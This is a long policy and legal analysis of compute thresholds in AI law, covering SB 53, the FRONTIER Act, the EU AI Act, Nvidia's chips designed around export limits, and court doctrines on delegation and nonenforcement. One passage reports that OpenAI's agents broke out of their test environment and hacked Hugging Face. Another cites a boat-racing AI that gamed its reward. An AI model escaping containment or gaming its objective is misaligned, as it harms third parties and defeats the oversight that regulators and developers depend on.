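*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor *g* of about six each year. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It gives each model a number for ability and each test a number for difficulty, chosen so that the gap between the two predicts the score. It then estimates how much of the rise in ability came from extra compute and how much from better methods. If ability rises by *a* for every tenfold increase in compute and by *b* for every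 year of better methods, *g* is roughly 10^(*b*/*a*).

| Years after enactment | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year | Sixtyfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At the sixfold annual rate, the computation needed for the dangerous ability halves in less than five months. After about 15 months it falls below 10^25 operations, so even the EU's lower threshold would miss it.

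The threefold column is close to earlier estimates. The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post about how little compute later developers need to match an ability that somebody has already reached. One critic replied that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. The bottom right cell is also doubtful, because a single A100 chip could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in about two and a half weeks, and nobody expects one old chip to reproduce a three-year-old frontier model that fast. Catching up may be very quick at first, but it can't stay that fast for long.

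The sixfold calculation also rests on assumptions that could fail. It assumes a steady rate, although Ho and colleagues measured an average over past models. It treats ability as one number, although the compute needed to help with biological weapons might fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed for mathematics. It also assumes that better methods spread. If a leading company keeps its methods secret, the compute requirement falls for that company long before it falls for others, and a legislator worried about small, careless developers has more time than the table suggests.

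If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, then two years after Congress sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, a model trained with just under that amount will be as capable as one that would have needed 3.6 × 10^27 operations when Congress voted. The effect is the same as if Congress had raised the threshold 36-fold.

### Too many models

Compute budgets for the largest models have also grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed such thresholds in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year, and assumed that 40 per cent of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different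 sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

| Line | Public models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Very few of these models would be at the frontier in any one year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number within a factor of ten of the largest training run will hold steady at 14 to 16 a year. Most of the growth above a fixed threshold therefore comes from models that have fallen well behind the leaders. Kumar and Manning warn that their dataset omits obscure models, which would make the totals too low. They also warn that some of the models they count would fall outside American and European law, for example because their makers release them only in China.

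In October 2026, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that used a threshold of 10^25 operations. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations behind leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

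Sacks is right about the direction, and Kumar and Manning's numbers support him. But whether 165 models is too many depends on the law's purpose. If lawmakers want to regulate a handful of rich companies at the frontier, most of the 165 are covered by mistake. If they want to regulate any model that can do a certain kind of damage, the total may be growing because there are more dangerous models, since a model doesn't become safe when a rival overtakes it. Defences could improve enough to make older dangerous abilities matter less, but that would need separate evidence.

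### Too few models

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year used less than 10^26 operations, and that "in many cases they used considerably less". Anthropic says these include models that "have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. Kumar and Manning relied on such estimates, so some of the models they counted as above a threshold may have been below it.

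Kaplan's low figures include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on X by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, which backslashN cites. Under California's wording, most of the year's Claude models therefore appear to fall outside the definition of a frontier model, unless synthetic data or some other disputed item would put them over the threshold.

Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer under SB 53 if even one of its models crossed the law's threshold. However, some of the law's duties apply model by model. For example, a developer has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but not when it releases a model below the threshold, however capable.

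The word "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions, which could be the models that matter. Nesov thinks the figures are consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He reasons that if Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26, and methods have since become about three times as efficient, a rival would still need about 10^26 to match it. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how the disclosure could be true while the threshold still catches the most dangerous models, at least for now. backslashN is more pessimistic, concluding that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters may already be close to missing dangerous training runs.

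Kaplan's figures make the choice of threshold look worse than Sacks's complaint alone does. Sacks compared the 10^25 threshold with models trained with 10^27 operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than ten times the threshold amount. A threshold of 10^25 would probably cover many of them, along with a large number of start-ups in a few years. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt the start-ups but miss the Claude models.

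California's legislators had some warning when they took this risk. In a committee analysis, California State Assembly staff list the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

SB 53's harm threshold, like its compute threshold, can be too high. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and its definition of a catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Newsom's veto of his broader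 bill two years earlier.

### How Nvidia designed around the chip limits

AI models have mostly fallen below numerical thresholds as a side effect of better development methods. But Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, twice designed chips to fall below American export limits.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so a chip gains little by switching to shorter numbers. SB 53 lacks this correction. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600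 gigabytes a second.

Link speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. But a chip needed a licence only if it met the thresholds for both processing performance and link speed, so Nvidia had to lower only one of them. In November 2022 it announced the A800, which kept all of the A100's processing performance but had a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second. It later reduced the link speed of the much more powerful H100 too, and sold the result in China as the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

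On 17 October 2023, eleven months after the A800 appeared, the department dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also began measuring performance density, the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers couldn't get round the limit by combining many small, dense chips. Below the main limit of 4,800, it now controlled chips scoring at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned companies that designed chips around a cut-off: "I'm going to control it the very next day."

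Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, just under both limits. The regulation did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and the H20 had more of it than the H100. Generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so although the H20 was poor for pretraining, it was good for running models, which is a large part of reinforcement learning.

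| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Controlled in October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | about 3,350 | Controlled in October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | about 3,350 | Free until October 2023 |
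| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | about 4,000 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | about 4,800 | Licences case by case from January 2026 |

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. By August the administration had agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. In January 2026 a regulation replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

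The new ceiling is more than four times the 2022 threshold of 4,800, which still determined whether an exporter needed a licence. The increase probably reflects changing views about trade with China more than new technical knowledge about chips. The chip limits have therefore changed for two different reasons, Nvidia's redesigns and a change of government. Bills now in Congress would put some of these limits into statute.

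### Misspecification and the case for arbitrary lines

Winter and Bullock call the general problem "governance misspecification", which happens when a law relies on a proxy that fails to serve the law's purpose. They take the idea from AI safety research, where an ideal specification is what the designers want, a design specification is what they build into the system, and a revealed specification is what the system does. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. The boat drove in circles collecting bonuses, crashed into other boats and sometimes caught fire. Similarly, officials tried to keep powerful training chips out of China by setting two numerical thresholds, and China received the A800, a powerful training chip with slower links.

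Governments have also complied with the text of a security rule while defeating its purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it did not count as being in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a better definition in 1979.

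Proxies can also cover too much from the start. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined an autonomous vehicle so loosely that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace the law. Winter and Bullock expect compute thresholds to become both too broad and too narrow, because computing gets cheaper while models below the threshold get better.

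The closest precedent for numerical thresholds on AI models and chips is the American control on supercomputer exports. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations a second. It raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. On average, the threshold doubled nearly once a year. In the late 1990s, engineers learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone could then exceed whatever limit the government set by linking uncontrolled machines, but the same kind of control stayed in force until 2006.

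Every numerical threshold is arbitrary, but many are still useful. Winter and Bullock accept this, citing Schauer's point that a speed limit is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though it sometimes gives the wrong result for a particular driver. Similarly, one can defend a threshold of 10^26 operations without claiming that a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 is more dangerous than one trained with 0.9 × 10^26. It is enough that models above the threshold are usually riskier and that companies can tell which side they are on. Misclassifying a model matters little if crossing the threshold only means filing a report, but much more if it means delaying a release.

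The reply works better for speed limits than for compute, since the speed at which a car becomes dangerous hardly changes over decades. A compute threshold may still be useful. Lawmakers can fix drift alone by changing the number, as the government did with supercomputers through most of the 1990s. Clusters were a worse problem because the power of a single machine no longer determined what a buyer could do, and after that no number would have worked.

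It is hard to tell from Kaplan's disclosure whether the training compute threshold is out of date or compute itself has stopped being a good proxy for danger. If Nesov is right that the strongest Claude models used well over 10^26 operations, compute still separates them from weaker models, and legislators mainly need a better number. If models far below the threshold are as dangerous as those far above it, legislators need a different proxy.

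## Keeping a threshold current, and who may change it

Sponsors of AI bills often promise that the law will keep up with the technology. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Representative Sara Jacobs, describes the planned SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes". A law's updating clause determines how it adapts and who controls its scope after enactment. An official who can change the threshold can release a company from the statute without ever declining to bring a case. Inaction also matters, because a fixed compute threshold covers more outdated models each year and misses more capable ones.

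### Advice to the legislature

Under SB 53, the threshold stays at 10^26 operations until California's legislature passes a new bill. From 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but its recommendations are not binding. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders could check.

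An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. The California Assembly Privacy Committee (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a US Senate bill that never passed, used a similar method. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress any recommended changes to the 10^26 definition, based on what models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats. Careless drafting would have let a company argue over whether a recommendation changed the law by itself, because the main definition applied "except as provided in" the paragraph on recommendations, which was headed "alternate definition". The better reading is that the definition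 would not have changed until Congress acted.

A hostile official who can only advise can do little harm beyond recommending no change or reporting late. But the legislature may ignore good advice. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and a recommendation to change one number would have to wait with them. Advice is probably more useful in California, where the legislature passed SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed its predecessor.

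### Power to move the number either way

The vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a state agency could have updated the compute figures after 2027 but not the dollar figures. The fixed dollar threshold would have limited overreach, because even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to almost nothing, it could not have reached a start-up that spent $5 million on training. But the agency also could not have covered a dangerous model if better methods had made it possible to train one for $60 million.

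The European Commission has broader powers. Under Article 51 of the AI Act it can amend the 10^25 presumption to reflect better algorithms or hardware. It can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria for designation include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A company whose model exceeds 10^25 can argue that it is an exception, and a company whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

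By the end of 2025 the Commission had neither changed the 10^25 threshold nor designated a model below it. This is weak evidence that it is unwilling to use these powers, since the duties on these models had applied only since August 2025. If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, the presumption will cover more and more ordinary models, whose makers will have to apply for exceptions. Designation lets the Commission cover an efficient model below the threshold without lowering it for everyone.

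A captured Commission could raise the threshold as a concession in trade talks, or designate models from companies it dislikes. Under the Act, either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block an amendment within three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power to make them. Congress cannot give one of its chambers the same veto, for reasons explained below.

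### Power to raise but not to lower

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four other members, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who "may by regulation increase" that number but not reduce it. The same applies to the revenue and spending figures that sort developers into tiers. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. An increase needs public notice and comment and cannot take effect until 180 days after publication.

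A rule that thresholds can only be raised makes sense for the dollar figures, because inflation gradually pushes smaller companies over a fixed threshold. It also responds to David Sacks's complaint that a fixed compute threshold will eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. But it does nothing about capable models below the threshold, which Kaplan's disclosure suggests are already common.

The FRONTIER Act's criteria for updating a threshold can support either raising or lowering it. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mostly a reason to lower the number. But the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one arising from a frontier developer's frontier model, so a model below the 10^26 threshold cannot present a catastrophic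 risk, whatever it can do. An official who follows the definitions literally will therefore only ever find that the threshold should be raised.

An Under Secretary hostile to the Act could raise the threshold to 10^29 and leave nobody to regulate. A court could strike down that regulation for ignoring the criteria, if somebody were entitled to sue. A later administration might be unable to undo the increase, because the bill does not clearly allow the threshold to be lowered. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a generally admiring commentary on the bill, recommends reversing the power so that the Under Secretary can lower the threshold. It also points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and that the bill provides no money for the office.

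### A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations

The previous section described a model with 200 billion parameters that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. Suppose a company releases such a model a year after the FRONTIER Act becomes law. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will be as capable as a model trained with 3.6 × 10^26 operations on the day of enactment, more than three times the threshold Congress chose.

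If the company has trained nothing larger, it is not a frontier developer under the bill. It does not have to publish a report on the model, or tell the government if the model escapes its control or someone steals a copy. Spending $20 billion on AI would not change this, because only frontier developers can belong to the higher tiers. The Commerce Secretary could not suspend the model in an emergency either, since that power covers only frontier models. The one exception is that an emergency order against a frontier model also covers any model that a developer later trains largely on the frontier model's outputs.

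A company that has also trained a larger model is a frontier developer, but most of its duties apply only to the larger model.

State law might not fill the gap. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office says that the bill's preemption clause targets state laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. In places the clause refers to catastrophic risks, which only frontier models can present, so a state could argue that it may still regulate smaller models. But the part on incident reporting covers safety incidents involving any "AI model". Under that wording, no state could require the company to report a loss of control, even though federal law would not require it.

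Oddly, the federal government might have more freedom to restrict this model than a larger one. The bill makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit does not apply to models below the threshold, so the President could still try to use export controls or other general powers against them.

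Two years later, the Under Secretary might review the threshold and see all of this clearly, and could do no more than describe it in the published decision. Other laws and bills would treat the same model differently:

| Law or bill | Does it cover the model? | Who could bring the model in? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | Congress, by passing a new law |
| 2024 Senate bill | No | Congress, after advice from the Commerce Secretary |
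| SB 53 | No | California's legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |
| SB 1047 | No | A state agency after 2027, but only if training cost more than $100 million |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by presumption | Already covered, though the company can argue for an exception |

### Expiry dates and formulas

An expiry date forces a decision without relying on an official. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a longer draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress did nothing, the states would have regained their powers, so companies that wanted one national law would have had a reason to return to Congress and bargain over an updated one. The FRONTIER Act dropped the time limit, which removed that incentive.

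Expiry works less well for the duties, because opponents only have to block renewal to end them. Officials can also work around a lapse. The Export Administration Act, the main law on exports of sensitive technology, expired in 2001, and presidents kept its controls in force under emergency powers until Congress replaced it in 2018. A drafter who distrusts the executive should therefore attach the expiry date to what industry wants, such as preemption or an exemption, and make the safety duties permanent.

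A formula can update the threshold automatically. The simplest would divide it by a fixed factor each year, as in the previous section's equation, but Congress has to guess the rate in advance. If the law assumes that efficiency improves threefold a year and the true figure is sixfold, the threshold will be eight times too high after three years.

Congress could instead set the threshold at one-tenth of the largest known training run. That would keep the law focused on the frontier, and Kumar and Manning expect the number of models in that range to stay roughly constant. But a single company could then raise the threshold for its rivals by training a larger model. If the largest run grew from 10^27 to 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 10^27, and the law would no longer cover models in between, even though none had become safer. The government would also need accurate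 figures for the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

Updating a threshold by formula does not entirely remove human control over it. If the threshold follows a published index of AI progress, whoever calculates the index can move the threshold by changing the method.

### Triggers other than compute

Compute was a better proxy for capability when the EU drafted the AI Act. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining then accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) argues that model-based triggers are a poor target anyway, because a system's abilities increasingly depend on factors beyond the model, such as the software around it. It also doubts that a regulator could easily keep such triggers up to date.

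A trigger based on the company's spending avoids this problem. A company that spends billions on AI development probably has a dangerous model, even if each of its models took few operations. Spending is also easier to audit than compute. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on AI development over three years, including spending by affiliates and regardless of how accountants classify it. But it uses spending only to sort companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. If $1 billion in spending were enough by itself, the Act would probably cover the developer of the 6 × 10^25 model. A spending trigger would still miss a small team that built on somebody else's open model.

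Revenue is a worse proxy. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a revenue threshold in the June 2026 federal draft. The Canary Institute's commentary calls the gap this creates the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion and had almost nothing on its website. Such a company could train frontier models with investors' money and avoid every duty that depends on revenue. The FRONTIER Act only partly closes this gap. Its basic tier has no revenue test, but its large tier requires both $1 billion in spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A developer with $10 billion in spending and no revenue would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor.

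Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with popularity, such as addiction or fraud. It does not work for a model that a company uses only internally, or one that helps a single customer build a weapon.

Measured capability comes closest to what lawmakers care about. But Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks "saturate within years or even months": leading models score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. A statute that named a benchmark would therefore need updating more often than one that named a number of operations. Their method of putting many benchmarks on a single scale could help, because officials could add new tests without changing the threshold. A company would still learn the result only after training the model, and would have an incentive to make the model do badly on the test.

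Weil and colleagues recommend pairing a compute threshold with capability evaluations, exemptions or more than one definition. If a model must exceed both a compute and a capability threshold, the law covers fewer models than it would with the compute threshold alone. If exceeding either is enough, the law would also cover a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold, such as one trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. However, an official could keep such models out by refusing to run the capability test.

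### What Congress may hand over

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to give it away. In practice, an agency may make binding regulations if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one.

The Supreme Court declined to impose a stricter limit on delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a rate or a cap itself. The Court held, by six votes to three, that it was enough for Congress to state a general policy and the limits of the agency's power.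 It read the duty to collect what was "sufficient" for the programme as ruling out collecting much more as well as much less.

An official who regularly adjusts a compute threshold is in a similar position, so Congress need not set an upper or lower limit on it. The Court also allowed a private company to calculate the figures behind the rate, because the FCC made the final decision. A private standards body could therefore propose a new AI threshold if an official had to approve it. Delegation calls for more care when violations carry criminal penalties, but in *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Court let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances, because the statute set out the factors to consider.

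The major questions doctrine is a greater obstacle. An agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an old provision on emission limits to shift the country's electricity production away from coal. Likewise, a power to "update definitions" in a law about mass casualties would be weak support for regulating every chatbot, but stronger support for lowering a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.

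Vague words can also restrain an official who wants to regulate less. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the FCC had the power to "modify" phone companies' duty to file their prices, and used it to exempt every long-distance company except AT&T. The Court rejected this, holding that "modify" means to change moderately. "Increase", the word in the FRONTIER Act, has no such limit.

After *Loper Bright*, the wording of a statute's trigger can determine who sets the threshold. If a statute covers "the most capable models" and an agency announces that this means models trained with more than 10^25 operations, judges need not accept that number. If the statute instead covers "models that the Secretary determines by regulation to be the most capable", a court checks only whether the Secretary stayed within the statute's limits and gave good reasons.

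A clause for the invented Act that should survive all three doctrines might read:

> This Act applies to a model trained with more operations than the threshold. The threshold is 10^26 operations until the Secretary sets another by regulation. The Secretary may raise or lower the threshold, by no more than a factor of ten in any twelve months, to the level that the Secretary determines will best cover models able to contribute to mass casualties. The Secretary shall consider training efficiency, the results of capability tests and the burden on small developers.

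The purpose and the listed factors supply the intelligible principle. The words "raise or lower" expressly authorise the change, and "the Secretary determines" gives the choice to that official. The annual limit prevents a sudden extension to ordinary software but still allows the threshold to keep up with a sixfold annual gain.

### Keeping Congress involved

The clause still allows a hostile Secretary to raise the threshold ten thousandfold in a four-year term. Congress might once have given the power to an independent commission whose members the President could not fire at will. But the Canary Institute notes that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended such protections for agency officials.

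A US statute cannot let one chamber of Congress cancel a change to a threshold, as either the Parliament or the Council can in the EU. The Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration service agreed to suspend his deportation. The House of Representatives then reversed that decision by resolution, under a statute that allowed either chamber to do so. The Court held that a resolution changing a person's legal rights is legislation, so both chambers must pass it and the President must have the chance to sign or veto it. The same reasoning rules out vetoes by a committee or by both chambers without the President.

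The Court removed the veto from the statute but left the immigration service's power in place. A drafter who adds an unlawful veto to an AI statute could likewise leave an official free to move the threshold with no check from Congress.

Congress still has several lawful ways to check a change to a threshold. It can make the change wait for, say, 90 days after the official reports it, so that members have time to pass a law against it. The Congressional Review Act already lets Congress cancel a new regulation by joint resolution, with a simplified procedure in the Senate. The President must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto, so the Act rarely works against a regulation that the sitting President supports. After a cancellation, the Act also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar regulation without a new law, so if Congress cancelled one reduction in a compute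 threshold, the threshold could stay where it was for years.

Requiring Congress to approve a change is stricter, because the change would take effect only after both chambers passed a joint resolution and the President signed it. This satisfies *Chadha* because the resolution is itself a law. Nothing would change if Congress did nothing, so the method suits whichever kind of change lawmakers fear more. Lawmakers who worry about overreach could require approval for lowering the threshold. If they worry about an administration that wants to free companies from the rules, they should require approval for raising it and let the official lower it without approval.

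Required approval does not stop an official from refusing to lower the threshold. Congress could combine the approval requirement with a formula, so that the threshold fell to a third of its previous level each year unless the Secretary gave reasons for a different reduction, and only Congress could raise it. A minimum level of spending, similar to the dollar figure in SB 1047, would keep small developers exempt as the threshold fell. The remaining danger is that the formula would lower the threshold too fast, but the companies affected would have the motive and the lobbyists to bring the matter to Congress.

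## When the executive declines to enforce, or enforces selectively

An official who has no power to raise a compute threshold can get much the same result by ignoring violations above it. American law makes this easy because a company that an agency punishes can challenge the agency in court, while people who want the agency to punish someone else usually can't. Careful drafting can change this somewhat, mainly through provisions addressed to the agency, although most of the debate about rules and standards concerns provisions addressed to companies.

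### *Heckler v. Chaney*

The leading case began when death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas, which had adopted lethal injection, petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They argued that the FDA had approved the drugs for medical uses but not for executions, and that untrained staff might cause a painful death. They asked it to put warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecuting the suppliers. The commissioner refused, partly because the agency's jurisdiction was unclear. The commissioner added that the agency could decline to act even if its jurisdiction were clear, since it generally pursued such cases only when it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. A federal appeals court sent the case back and ordered the agency to "fulfill its statutory function".

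The Supreme Court reversed, unanimously ruling against the prisoners. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies work, people can sue over an agency's action or failure to act, unless the law commits the matter to the agency's discretion. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, Justice Rehnquist (1985) wrote that courts should presume this exception covers refusals to enforce. He reasoned that an agency is better placed than a judge to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win and whether the money is better spent elsewhere. An agency also doesn't coerce anyone by refusing to act, and its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which courts have long left to the executive.

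The prisoners pointed out that violators of the drug statute "shall be imprisoned" or fined. Rehnquist answered that this is standard wording in criminal laws and does not oblige anyone to prosecute. So a mandatory penalty for companies does not oblige the agency to seek it. The invented Act gives even less basis for such a duty, because under it the Attorney General "may" seek a penalty.

The presumption has limits, and an AI bill could be drafted to use them. A court can review a refusal if Congress has given the agency guidelines on when to enforce. In a footnote, Rehnquist left open whether courts can also review a refusal when an agency refuses only because it thinks it lacks jurisdiction, or when it has "consciously and expressly" adopted a general policy so extreme that it abdicates its responsibilities. His example of abdication was *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), in which an appeals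 court ordered the federal government to act against segregated schools and colleges that it was still funding. Justice Brennan, who joined the opinion, listed other refusals that he thought remained open to challenge, including a refusal to enforce a regulation that is still in effect.

Justice Marshall agreed with the result but thought the presumption would protect an agency even if its claim of scarce resources was a sham. He preferred ordinary review with a lot of deference. He also doubted the comparison with prosecutors, who deal with past crimes, whereas people usually petition a regulator to prevent a future injury, such as one from an unsafe nuclear plant. A complaint that a company is about to release a dangerous model looks more like that kind of petition than like a request to prosecute someone, but Marshall's view did not prevail.

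### When "shall" binds an agency

Ten years before, in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), the Court had let a suit over nonenforcement go ahead. A losing candidate in a union election had complained to the Secretary of Labor, who investigated and declined to sue the union. By statute, the Secretary "shall investigate" a member's complaint and, on finding probable cause of a violation, "shall" bring a civil action within 60 days. Rehnquist distinguished the case because Congress had taken away the Secretary's discretion and defined when to sue. Even so, the Court in *Dunlop* required only that the Secretary give written reasons, limited judges to asking whether those reasons were arbitrary, and left open whether a judge could order the Secretary to sue.

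The word "shall" in a statute does not necessarily make enforcement mandatory. One evening in June 1999, Jessica Gonzales's estranged husband took their three daughters in violation of a restraining order. She contacted the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, repeatedly until after midnight, and they kept telling her to wait. At about 3:20 a.m. he opened fire at the police station and died in the exchange. The police found the girls' bodies in his truck. Colorado law provided that an officer "shall use every reasonable means to enforce" such an order and "shall arrest" the violator or seek a warrant. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that even this wording did not make enforcement truly mandatory, given the long tradition of police discretion. A real mandate would need "some stronger indication". The Court also noted that the statute let Gonzales start contempt proceedings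 but did not mention any power to request an arrest.

The two cases raised different legal questions, since Gonzales claimed a constitutional right against a town and the union candidate wanted a court to review a federal official's decision. The statutes were also worded differently. The Labor Secretary had to take one particular act after a complaint from a person the statute identified, while the Colorado officers had several alternatives and a general instruction to be reasonable.

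The Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) turned this difference into something close to a test. Environmental groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress might later protect. The Bureau had a mandatory duty to manage the land "so as not to impair" its suitability as wilderness, but the justices unanimously held that the groups could not enforce that duty. A court can compel an agency to act only if the action is discrete and the law requires it, because otherwise judges would be supervising whole programmes. Justice Scalia contrasted this with a law that told the Federal Communications Commission to issue certain regulations within six months. A court could have ordered the Commission to issue them, though without dictating their content.

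| Wording | Case | Could a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency "is authorized" to investigate, and violators "shall be imprisoned" | *Heckler* | No |
| The Secretary "shall investigate" a complaint and, on probable cause, "shall" sue | *Dunlop* | Yes, by reviewing the Secretary's reasons |
| Officers "shall arrest" or seek a warrant | *Castle Rock* | Not at the victim's request |
| Manage land "so as not to impair" it | *Norton* | No |
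| Issue regulations within six months | Scalia's example in *Norton* | Yes, but only the timing |

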